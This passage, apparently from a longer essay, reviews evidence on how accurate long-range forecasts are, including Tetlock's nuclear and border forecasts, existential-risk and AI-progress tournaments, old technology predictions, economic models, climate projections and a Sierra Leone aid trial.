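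Of the 42 nuclear questions, five ended in a change within 25 years. These five involved only three countries. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea count twice because both groups had to forecast them. Of the 40 questions about borders and secession, nine ended in a change, including South Sudan's secession and Russia's seizure of Ukrainian territory.

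Averaged over all three periods, the nuclear specialists had a Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for the other participants. Both groups were well calibrated, so nearly all of the difference came from resolution. The specialists' forecasts accounted for 59% of the variation in outcomes and the others' for 30%. Expertise gave no advantage on borders, where the specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092.

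Error also grew 2.5 times faster on borders than on nuclear questions, by about 0.005 a year compared with 0.002. Rising base rates cannot explain this difference, because the error of someone who always stated the correct base rate would have risen by about 0.08 between the 5-year and 25-year questions on either subject. The nuclear specialists' error rose by 0.03, while both groups' error on borders rose by 0.09.

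Forecasters of border changes lost skill at longer ranges. Their error was about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only about an eighth lower at 25. The nuclear specialists also lost skill, but they still had far more at 25 years than the border forecasters did. Their error was lower than the base rate's by two-thirds at 10 years and by half at 25.

Another way to look for lost skill is to compare the average probability forecasters gave to changes that happened with the average they gave to changes that did not. Rising base rates do not directly affect the gap between the two averages.

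| Subject | Forecasters | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Specialists | 58% and 3% | 62% and 4% | 72% and 9% |
| Nuclear weapons | Others | 38% and 5% | 44% and 6% | 52% and 13% |
| Borders and secession | Specialists | 28% and 3% | 37% and 6% | 37% and 14% |
| Borders and secession | Others | 37% and 4% | 46% and 7% | 41% and 14% |

In forecasts about nuclear weapons, both specialists and non-specialists distinguished countries that would change from those that wouldn't at least as well 25 years ahead as 5 years ahead, although the 5-year figures for changes come from Pakistan alone. In forecasts about borders, both groups distinguished the two kinds of country less well beyond ten years.

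Tetlock and colleagues suspect that the nuclear specialists used a fairly simple method, which may have required answers to only four questions about a country: whether it had an active weapons programme, whether it felt its existence was under threat, whether alliances or treaties could reassure it, and whether sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea tested its first weapon nine years later. Building a bomb also depends on engineering that specialists understand well, and Tetlock and colleagues think political science has no equally firm principles for predicting when borders will change. Their explanation is reasonable, but they arrived at it after seeing the results.

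### How much the 25-year results can bear

Tetlock and colleagues chose questions that gave forecasters a fair chance. They wanted slow-moving subjects on which some countries, but fewer than a quarter, would change within 25 years. They avoided questions that nobody could have answered, such as who would be president of the United States in 2022, and questions that were too easy, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear bomb. The results therefore show that some political outcomes are predictable 25 years ahead, but not how common such outcomes are.

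The answer scale was also crude. Participants could choose only multiples of 10% and were instructed to round down to zero if the true figure seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The data don't show whether a participant who answered zero meant one chance in thirty or one in a million, and this low end of the scale matters most to anyone interested in extreme risks.

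The specialists' lead on nuclear weapons is statistically significant, but the test treats 126 combinations of country and period as separate observations when they are far from independent. Many countries appear in both years, and a country that changes within five years has also changed within 10 and 25. The positive cases involve only three countries in one fairly quiet period of history, and the specialists' assumptions may have happened to fit that period.

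To test this suspicion, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if history had gone differently. When they assumed that Iran had acquired nuclear weapons between 2008 and 2022, the specialists' lead grew slightly. When they assumed that Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya had acquired them too, everyone's scores became much worse, but the specialists stayed ahead. The specialists were not simply more alarmist, either. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Three countries is still a small sample, but these results count against the idea that the specialists' lead depended on one lucky turn of events.

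The team also extended the results to 50 and 100 years with a curve of the form

score = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

where t is the number of years ahead, and α and β take whatever values best fit the forecasts for 5, 10 and 25 years. On this curve, the nuclear specialists still beat someone who always says 50% a century ahead, while forecasts about borders fall to that level soon after 50 years. Neither result is worth much. Three points in time cannot establish the shape of a curve over a century. This one also climbs towards 1, the score of someone who is always certain and always wrong, whereas people who have run out of information can state a base rate and never score worse than 0.25 on average if it is right. And always saying 50% is a weak competitor when few countries change.

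### How one war would reverse the ranking

In 1997 the participants also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. On average, the nuclear specialists said 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the others said 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists again had the better Brier score, 0.01 compared with 0.06. If someone had used one before 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. If the first use had come between 2007 and 2022, the others would also have had the better score, 0.37 compared with 0.40.

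This reversal follows from how forecasts are scored. Whoever gives an event the lower probability scores better if it does not happen and worse if it does. Over dozens of separate events, luck would tend to even out and the people with the more accurate probabilities would come out ahead, but the score on a single event that did not happen mostly reflects who was less worried about it.

Going 25 years without a nuclear war also doesn't settle which forecasters were right about the risk. If the risk had been 5% a year, the chance of avoiding one for the whole period would have been 28%. At 0.5% a year, it would have been 88%. The absence of a nuclear war therefore favours the lower figure by only about three to one. Many of the risks that concern longtermists present the same problem, and some, such as human extinction, would leave nobody to score the forecasts.

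The two groups' forecasts for the distant future were almost the same, so trusting the specialists because of their record would make little difference there. Their average probabilities of nuclear war were 29% and 30% within 50 years, and 40% and 42% within 100.

In the forecasts about countries, Tetlock and colleagues also found that most participants who began with a probability of 10% or more raised it too little as the period lengthened. If the risk stays constant, a 20% chance of a change within five years implies a 1 − 0.8² = 36% chance within ten years and a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance within 25. The nuclear specialists came closest to the correct figures. Some of the others may have expected the risk to fall over time, but if not, their long-range answers contradicted their short-range ones.

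### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation that Tetlock helped to found, brought together 169 people to forecast threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts on these threats. One aim was to find out whether people who are good at short-range forecasting hold different views about the long run. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, and the institute gives the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

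Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did much better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants.

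However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend will continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and none that it beat the trend rule. The institute points out that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or slow-moving quantities, whose trends continued. Such questions suit simple rules. Still, this is a poor result for people who were selected for their forecasting ability or knowledge and were looking no more than three years ahead.

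Both groups underestimated how well AI systems would perform. The institute compared the groups' probabilities with the results AI systems later achieved on three tests (mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Result achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics test (MATH) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
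| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Reading test (QuALITY) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In all these cases the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. This may partly explain why the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

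Forecasters in another tournament also underestimated scores on AI tests. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined their forecasts, which Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019 from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. The forecasters overestimated the growth of supercomputers and the number of research papers, so across all the questions they showed no overall bias in either direction. People who correctly predict one measure of a technology's progress may misjudge others, which makes it hard to predict a technology's effects on the world from a forecast of test scores.

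In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate people had clustered around high or low estimates, that would have been some reason to prefer those estimates.

Short-run skill may still be relevant to long-run judgement, because the participants were all fairly similar in accuracy and 38 questions is too few to rank them reliably. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation that in a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster with noisy estimates would beat a perfect forecaster 24% of the time. With so much luck in the scores, a real connection between accuracy and views on long-run risk could look close to zero. For now, the forecasters' records give little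 help in deciding whether to trust those who are worried about long-run risk or those who aren't. More of the questions resolve in 2030.

### Why distant questions can look easy

Public forecasting websites have far more data than any of these tournaments, and some of it appears to show that accuracy does not fall as people forecast further ahead. Dillon (2021), in *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons and levels of forecaster experience*, analysed 47,548 predictions from PredictionBook, a website where people record forecasts on any topic. The average Brier score was 0.162 both for predictions less than a year ahead and for those one to three years ahead. It improved to 0.149 for three to five years and 0.140 for more than five, although only 1,369 predictions reached that far.

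Forecasts made within an organisation show the same pattern. Open Philanthropy's staff often attach probabilities to statements about the grants they recommend, for instance that a charity will have staff in two more countries by a certain date. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, scored 743 of these predictions and found no clear relationship between their accuracy and how far ahead they were made. The average Brier score was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Only 13% of the staff's predictions were for four or more years ahead. Staff usually judged whether their own predictions had come true, and they had not yet scored many of those that were due.

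These grant predictions come closer than most forecasts to what a longtermist donor wants to know, but they are still forecasts of what will happen rather than of the grant's effect. A staff member may correctly predict that a charity will open two offices without knowing whether it would have opened them anyway.

Dillon and Prieto both suggest that people choose different kinds of question for short-range and long-range forecasts. A grant officer may be willing to predict whether a charity will hire someone by the summer, but not who will be running it in six years. If she does make a six-year prediction, she will probably pick something that looks settled. Average accuracy can therefore be higher for longer-range forecasts even if every kind of question gets harder to predict further ahead.

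Suppose that easy questions have an average Brier score of 0.05 at one year and 0.10 at five, while hard questions average 0.20 and 0.24. If a fifth of the one-year questions are easy, the overall one-year average is 0.17. If four fifths of the five-year questions are easy, the overall five-year average is about 0.13. Anyone who saw only the overall averages would wrongly conclude that people forecast more accurately at five years than at one, an example of Simpson's paradox.

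Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question removes this problem. When niplav did this for PredictionBook and Metaculus, the later forecasts were generally more accurate on both sites. But the analysis can't show how quickly accuracy fades, because the straight lines niplav fitted imply Brier scores above 1 for forecasts made more than a year ahead, which is impossible. Questions about whether something will happen by a certain date also become easier as the date approaches, because part of the period is already over, as in the earthquake example. A cleaner test would use questions about the state of the world on one fixed day, such as who governs a country on 1 January 2040, with forecasts made 15, 10, 5 and 1 years before.

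Dillon also found that the events people predicted happened less often than they expected, and that on both sites this error grew the further ahead they forecast. He suggests that forecasters neglect base rates and are reluctant to give a plausible story a low probability when it has plenty of time to come true. The pattern does not hold for every subject, since Tetlock's participants slightly underestimated how many borders would change. But Dillon's finding is a reason to be careful with long-range claims that something new will happen, especially when the person making them also chose the question.

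### AI forecasters

AI systems can answer thousands of questions quickly and cheaply, so they could eventually provide much larger samples than Tetlock's 47 participants. Karger, Bastani and colleagues built ForecastBench to compare the accuracy of these systems on a standard set of questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* notes that combining the forecasts of several language models usually improves accuracy, as it does with people. It also criticises an earlier study that found a group of models could rival a human crowd, because that study used only 30 questions.

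None of this is yet much evidence about forecasts over decades. Language models that can answer such questions are only a few years old, so none has a ten-year record. Researchers can't fairly test a current model on Tetlock's 1997 questions, because its training data covers the Pakistani and North Korean nuclear tests. They could train a model only on text written before 1997, but they would have to make sure no later text was included, and there would still be only two new nuclear powers to predict.

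Waiting for new forecasts to come due has a drawback too, because developers replace their models every few months. A ten-year forecast from today's models may prove excellent, but by the time anyone can score it, people will want to know whether to trust a very different system.

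## Old long-range forecasts and models checked against what happened

Researchers can check old forecasts instead of waiting decades to check new ones. People published thousands of predictions about the year 2000 long in advance, and several researchers have counted how many predictions of this kind came true. Their results range from 14% to 76%, and much of that spread comes from differences in how they counted.

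### Four counts of hits and misses

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Albright had a panel of experts grade the list. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with no more than 50% in any other field.

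Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that eight judges rated each of a hundred forecasts on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true down to "What were they thinking?". About 45 of the forecasts got an average rating in the top two grades. The judges gave some of their best marks to forecasts of pervasive computer use in business and satellite broadcasts received at home, and some of their worst to forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

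Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list. Muehlhauser takes this to mean they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, which would make them far too confident. If they had given each one a 92.5% chance, their Brier score would have been about 0.47, nearly twice as bad as the 0.25 they would have got by giving each one a 50% chance.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a stricter test to 300 technology forecasts. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within a set margin of the predicted date, equal to 30% of the time between the forecast and that date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000 had to come true between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for longer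 periods. Forecasts based on expert opinion were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

Carie Mullins, who had worked on that study, then applied the same rule to forecasts that covered more subjects and reached at least ten years ahead. For *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), her team took 761 gradable forecasts from 16 documents, including *The Limits to Growth* and the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and established what had happened for 435 of them. Of these, 152 (35%) were successes. The success rate was 41% for population and 37% for technology, but only 18% for the economy. It hardly changed with the length of the forecast, at 34% for ten years, 33% for 11 to 20 years and 36% for longer periods.

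The rule lets a ten-year forecast be off by up to three years in either direction and a thirty-year forecast by up to nine, so the flat line does not mean that forecasters were as precise at thirty years as at ten. Success rates also varied widely between documents. Forecasts in NASA's *Outlook for Space* succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 16% for a well-known 1964 RAND Corporation survey of experts.

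The highest count comes from Kott and Perconti's *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts, giving partial credit to those that were half right. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and other information technology averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

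| Study | Forecasts graded | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 technologies, up to 33 years ahead | A good average rating from eight judges | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 300, technology only | The event happened close to the predicted date | About 38% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 on six subjects, 10 or more years ahead | The event happened close to the predicted date | 35% |
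| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20–30 years ahead | The technology existed anywhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Suppose someone predicted in 1995 that armies would have a certain kind of drone by 2020, and the drone appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count the prediction as correct, because the drone existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would count it as a failure, because the drone arrived 15 years early and their rule allows an error of seven and a half years.

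A rule that counts a forecast as correct if what it predicts exists by the due date can also give credit for predicting things that already existed. Mullins's team found a 1964 forecast that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, although the bazooka dates from 1942.

Kott and Perconti made other choices that probably raised their figure. They reasonably left out statements too vague to assess, but this may have removed the weaker forecasters' work. Their list includes predictions that combat aircraft would carry powerful lasers and that no ground or air platform would have laser weapons, so at least one had to be wrong and the other had a good chance of being right. On the other hand, they turned cautious statements, such as that a technology was possible if research went well, into flat predictions, which may have made some forecasters look worse than they were. They also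 point out that they did not count important technologies that nobody on their list had predicted. Such a technology could badly hurt an army even if every forecast it had read came true.

### Why a hit rate says little about skill

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study but still concluded that he could learn little from this kind of exercise. Many old forecasts are too vague to grade. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be checked, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 can't, because nobody specified how accurate they had to be. Even a precise forecast may be impossible to check if nobody collected the right statistics. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would have more than a million people by 2000, but the available sources did not have figures for exactly that year, and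 people disagree about where a city ends.

The forecasters also had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent studies had gone back to check the results. The forecasters rarely stated probabilities, so we can't measure their calibration.

The most serious gap is the lack of a baseline. Two people who each predicted 100 events in 1970 could both have been right about 50 of them and still differ greatly in skill. If well-informed people at the time would have given each event on the first person's list a 5% chance, they would have expected only five to happen, so the first person forecast very well. If they would have given each event on the second person's list a 95% chance, they would have expected 95 to happen, so the second person chose unusually badly. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what other people thought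 in 1970, and hardly anyone wrote that down.

Kott and Perconti describe a small study that comes closer to having a baseline. In 1981 a group of forecasters considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved correct. Someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 5% of the time. This is some evidence of skill over 30 years, although an ordinary doctor in 1981 might also have done better than chance.

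Mullins found that forecasts over every length of time did better than uninformed guesses. Muehlhauser does not find this comparison convincing. It is hard to say what an uninformed guess about the date of an invention would be, since the guesser could choose any year or say the invention will never happen.

These problems also explain much of a dispute about famous futurists. On his blog Cold Takes, Open Philanthropy co-founder Karnofsky (2022) checked long-range predictions by three science fiction writers, many of which looked 50 or more years ahead. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half right, and Robert Heinlein got about 35%. Karnofsky thought Asimov's record was very impressive, because so many of his correct predictions were not obvious, but he thought Heinlein's was bad. He judged the overall record to be "fine". He also thought the comparison was unfair to present-day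 forecasts about AI, because the writers had put much less work into their predictions.

The blogger Dan Luu was much harsher in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*. He took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and considers their record poor. He wanted to know whether to trust people who now claim to foresee the problems of the next 10 to 50 years, and he thinks the futurists' record counts against longtermists who rely on such claims.

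Karnofsky and Luu graded different forecasters, so both could be right about their own samples. They also disagree about how to grade. In 1964, Asimov wrote that robots would exist in 2014 but would be neither common nor very good. A grader thinking of household robots would call this correct, but one thinking of the million or more robots working in factories by 2014 might call it wrong. A grader who knows that General Motors had already installed a robot in 1961 might give no credit for predicting that robots would exist. Across dozens of predictions like this, a generous grader and a strict one can report very different hit rates without either making a mistake.

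Even if they agreed on every grade, they could still disagree about whether 50% was a good score. Karnofsky's favourable verdict on Asimov depends on his sense of how surprising the predictions would have been in the 1960s. He has no baseline to check that sense against, and he already knows how things turned out. Hindsight tends to make correct predictions look obvious and wrong ones look foolish, so both verdicts are weak evidence.

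### Economic models tested on the past

Statistical models avoid several of these problems. A researcher can fit a model using only the data available in some past year, calculate a range for the decades that followed, and check whether the outcome fell inside it. Each range has a precise probability attached, and the researcher can repeat the test for many starting years and countries.

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested six models on 136 series of data, most of them running from the 1870s to 2020. The series covered ten quantities, such as income growth, inflation and interest rates, in up to 18 countries. For each series, they fitted the models to the first 48 years, forecast the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. The study has since appeared in the *Journal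 of Econometrics* (Lunsford and West 2026).

Each forecast was an interval meant to contain the outcome 68% of the time. The best model depended on what was being forecast. Growth and inflation tend to return to an average, so a model that assumes a steady pull back towards it worked well for them. Interest rates wander, so the best model for them was a "random walk", which uses the latest value as the forecast and widens the interval for dates further ahead. The table shows how often outcomes fell inside the intervals for the typical series, with the range for the middle half of the series in brackets.

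| Quantities and model | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth, inflation and similar quantities (return to average) | 70% (61–80%) | 66% (53–78%) | 54% (28–80%) |
| Interest rates and similar quantities (random walk) | 70% (58–77%) | 72% (39–84%) | 78% (44–89%) |

Lunsford and West conclude that these models are reasonably well calibrated at 10 and 25 years, but that none of the six is at 50 years. The result at 25 years is encouraging because the test period included the Great Depression and the Second World War. But Lunsford and West chose the best models after seeing how all six had done, which someone forecasting in 1918 could not have done.

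The failure at 50 years is harder to interpret. The forecasts for 1919–1968 and 1920–1969 share 49 of their 50 years, so they are almost the same test. A century of outcomes contains only two separate 50-year periods. With only two tests, even a perfect model will often appear to be right all the time, half the time or never. So the data cover too short a period to show whether anyone can make good 50-year forecasts.

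A calibrated interval can also be too wide to be useful. An estimate that a stranger is between 150 and 185 centimetres tall may be right 68% of the time, but it won't help a tailor. When Lunsford and West used the random walk for growth, inflation and similar quantities, its typical 25-year interval was 14 times as wide as the simplest model's and contained the outcome 98% of the time. For interest rates and similar quantities, the random walk was well calibrated at 25 years, but its intervals were still more than six times as wide as the simplest model's.

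NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022) gives the widths in ordinary units. The figures are for yearly averages in the United States from 2021 to 2045 and come from an earlier version of the study, which used fewer quantities. They appear beside the range between the US Social Security Administration's optimistic and pessimistic scenarios.

| Yearly average, 2021–2045 | Model's 68% interval | Social Security's range |
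|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person | 0.7% to 2.3% | 1.2% to 2.1% |
| Inflation | −0.4% to 5.1% | 1.8% to 3.0% |
| Long-term interest rate | −1.7% to 3.7% | 3.3% to 5.1% |

The model's range for inflation over the 25 years runs from prices falling by about 10% to prices more than tripling. At the end, $100 held in cash would buy what somewhere between $28 and $110 buys at the start, and there is about a one-in-three chance that the truth lies outside even this range. A person deciding how to save for retirement learns very little from such a forecast, however well calibrated it is. The growth forecast is more useful. It suggests that Americans will probably be between a fifth and three-quarters richer, so a planner can at least expect some growth.

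### How errors grow around a trend

The simplest of the six models shows why uncertainty about a trending quantity grows so quickly. In this model, the quantity changes each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock. The shocks are independent and have standard deviation σ. A forecaster with m years of data estimates the fixed amount by averaging the past changes, then extends the trend τ years ahead.

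She will be wrong for two reasons. The future shocks add up, and since they are independent, their total has a variance of σ²τ. Her estimate of the trend is also slightly off, because past shocks affected it. The variance of that estimate is σ²/m. She repeats the same mistake for every year of the forecast, so after τ years it is τ times as large, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

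variance = σ²(τ + τ²/m).

The formulas in Lunsford and West's online appendix (2024) give the same result when applied to the total change instead of the yearly average. With 20 years of data, the typical error is 2.5σ at five years (√(5 + 25/20) × σ) and about 13σ at 50 years (√(50 + 2,500/20) × σ).

For short forecasts, most of the error comes from future shocks. When the forecast is as long as the data record, future shocks and the mistake in the estimated trend contribute equally, and beyond that the trend mistake accounts for most of the error. Using 100 years of data instead of 20 reduces the error at 50 years from 13σ to under 9σ. More data cannot reduce it below about 7σ, because future shocks can't be predicted from past data.

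Stating a forecast as an average rate can make it look more accurate. With 20 years of data, the error in the predicted average yearly change falls from 0.5σ for a five-year forecast to 0.26σ for a 50-year one, because good and bad years partly cancel. But the error in the predicted level grows fivefold, and the level is what someone needs to know how rich people will be or how much a machine will cost.

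A trend can be useful even when the forecast error is large. Engineers often measure the cost of a technology on a logarithmic scale, where a steady percentage fall is a straight line. If a cost has been falling by about 10% a year on this scale, with shocks of about the same size, the 68% interval after 50 years runs from roughly 40 to 560 times cheaper. This range is very wide, but anyone who knew even the lower figure would know something important about the future.

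The formula also understates the uncertainty for many quantities, because it assumes that shocks are independent and that the underlying trend never changes. Lunsford and West tested this model. For the typical series on growth, inflation and similar quantities, its 68% intervals contained the outcome only 50% of the time at 10 years, 42% at 25 and 27% at 50. The figures were better for growth in income per person, at 65%, 70% and 43%. In other quantities, such as inflation and population growth, a high year tends to follow another high year, so the shocks cancel much less than the formula assumes.

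### Climate, population and energy

Climate models have one of the best records in long-range forecasting. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections of global average temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what happened. Ten were consistent with the observed warming. Some of the others were wrong mainly because the modellers misjudged how much greenhouse gas and other pollution people would emit. James Hansen's 1988 projection, for instance, was too warm largely because he overestimated future emissions of methane and CFCs. When Hausfather and colleagues allowed for such errors, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observed warming.

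The early projections also beat two simple baselines, assuming no change and extending the recent trend. Global temperatures had been roughly flat for about three decades before 1970, so neither baseline would have predicted the warming that followed. The modellers predicted it because they understood how carbon dioxide traps heat.

Forecasts of the world's total population have also been accurate, but for a different reason. A 1980 forecast had the population rising from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual population in 2000 was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Everyone over 20 in 2000 was already alive in 1980, and death rates for large populations change slowly, so the forecasters mainly had to estimate births.

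Under Mullins's rule, though, only 41% of the population forecasts succeeded. Some were about cities or regions, where migration makes prediction harder. The rule is also strict for quantities that change slowly. If a population grows by 1% a year and a forecast is 10% too high, the population will reach the predicted figure about ten years late. For a 20-year forecast, this counts as a failure, though many planners would accept a 10% error.

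Energy forecasters did worse. Mullins counted 10 successes among their 32 forecasts. In one forecast from 1967, the installed power of the European Economic Community, evidently meaning nuclear power, was to grow a hundredfold to 370,000 megawatts by 2000. All the world's nuclear plants combined had less capacity than that in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) reviewed forecasts made between 1950 and 1980 of American energy use in 2000. Most were too high, and the forecasters were too confident. They did not foresee how much more efficiently Americans would use energy after the oil crises of the 1970s.

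### What the predictable quantities have in common

Quantities that people have predicted well over decades tend to obey a known physical constraint, change slowly, or average over a very large number of separate events. Global temperature has all three features, and world population has the last two. Specialists' success in predicting the spread of nuclear weapons over 25 years may also be partly due to the engineering that a bomb requires.

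None of these features guarantees an accurate forecast. Energy use changes slowly and is the sum of millions of people's decisions, but averaging removes only independent errors. When the price of oil quadrupled, it pushed nearly everyone's decisions in the same direction.

Albright found that forecasts about information technology did much better than others, as did Kott and Perconti. Albright suggests that by 1967 people could see computers getting steadily cheaper and more capable, and only had to assume that this would continue. But no law of physics required it to continue, and nobody in 1967 could have been sure that this trend would last while the one in nuclear power would not. Anyone looking for the next predictable trend today has the same difficulty.

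Even the best of these results are about what the world would be like, not the effects of particular actions. Kahn and Wiener correctly predicted that businesses everywhere would use computers, but we can't infer from this what difference one more research grant in 1967 would have made. A trend that would continue whatever any one person did is easy to forecast but hard to change. The spread of computers was predictable partly because so many companies and governments were working on them, so if one laboratory had closed, others would probably have done much of the same work a little later.

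Predicting a technology is also much easier than predicting its effects on people. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives its author's impression from reading many old predictions, rather than a count, that futurists have been fairly good at judging what would become feasible. They were often too optimistic about when, and like everyone else they showed little ability to predict the long-term social consequences. Someone deciding in 1967 whether speeding up computers was a good idea would have needed to know those consequences.

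Of these forecasts, climate projections come closest to predicting the effects of an action. By correcting for emissions, Hausfather and colleagues tested whether modellers had correctly predicted how much warming a given amount of pollution would cause. Demographers and economists who only extend a trend could be accurate for 50 years without predicting what a new policy would change.

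## Trials that test forecasts of what an intervention will do

In a randomised trial, researchers use a lottery to decide who gets a programme. The two groups are alike on average at the start and then live through the same droughts, elections and price rises, so any later difference between them that is too large to be chance was caused by the programme. Researchers who return ten years later can measure the programme's ten-year effect and score any forecasts of it. These trials are the closest available test of the kind of prediction longtermists have to make, although they cover far shorter periods.

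Researchers usually express effects in standard deviations so they can compare an effect on income with one on weight or trust. If yearly incomes in the comparison group have a standard deviation of $500, a programme that raises the average by $100 has an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. Psychologists often call an effect of that size small.

A trial also measures its effect with some error, which limits how good any forecast can look. Suppose that the true effect is D, someone forecasts F, and the trial's estimate has a standard error of s. If the forecast is independent of the luck in the trial, the expected squared gap between forecast and estimate is

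(F − D)² + s².

With 400 people in each group, the standard error of the measured effect, s, is about 0.07 standard deviations. Even a forecaster who knew the true effect exactly would typically miss the measured effect by about that much, which is a third of a small effect (0.2 standard deviations).

### Eleven years in Sierra Leone

In *Long Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2021) studied GoBifo, a programme that the government of Sierra Leone ran with World Bank support. A lottery picked 118 of 236 villages to take part. Each chosen village received about $5,000 between 2005 and 2009 for small projects such as latrines and crop-drying floors. Staff also spent a total of six months in each one, training a committee to make decisions democratically and to include women and young men. The researchers measured the results in 2009 and again in 2016. Before analysing the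 second round, they asked 126 policymakers, academics and students to predict the results.

| Outcome | Effect in 2009 | Average forecast for 2016 | Effect in 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and economic activity | 0.298 | 0.218 | 0.204 |
| Local institutions | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.062 |

The average forecast for infrastructure was almost exactly right, but individual forecasts ranged from zero to 0.5, the top of the scale. For institutions, policymakers and students in Sierra Leone expected an effect of about 0.25, four times the real one. Of the 23 academics in economics and political science, 11 predicted exactly zero. Casey and her co-authors were too pessimistic about both outcomes. They conclude that experts can predict some effects but not others, and say they don't know how to tell in advance which effects are predictable.

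The experts also predicted what share of villages would enter a competition for a $2,500 grant. They expected 42%, but 98% entered, more than anyone in the sample had predicted. They expected the entry rate to be 7 percentage points higher in the GoBifo villages than in the others, but there was no such difference. So they misjudged the overall entry rate by 56 points and the programme's effect on it by only 7. This comparison slightly overstates their skill at predicting the effect, because there is little room for a difference when nearly every village enters.

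An Ebola epidemic killed over 4,000 people in Sierra Leone in 2014, between the two rounds of measurement. Nobody planning GoBifo in 2005 could have foreseen it. But the epidemic struck villages with and without the programme, and two years later the GoBifo villages still had better infrastructure. An intervention's effect can evidently last through events that would make a forecast of the country's future wrong.

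About a third of the effect on infrastructure and economic activity disappeared between 2009 and 2016, but some parts lasted much better than others. The GoBifo villages were 40 percentage points more likely to have a development committee in 2009, but only 17 points more likely in 2016. Their advantage in public buildings and other facilities, which need less upkeep than a committee, showed no detectable decline.

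However, the trial does not show how long the effects of a one-off intervention last. From 2010 the programme gave further grants to 60 of the 118 villages, and it did not choose those 60 at random. It also kept paying its staff until at least 2016. This second phase cost more than the first.

### Seven trials and 511 forecasters

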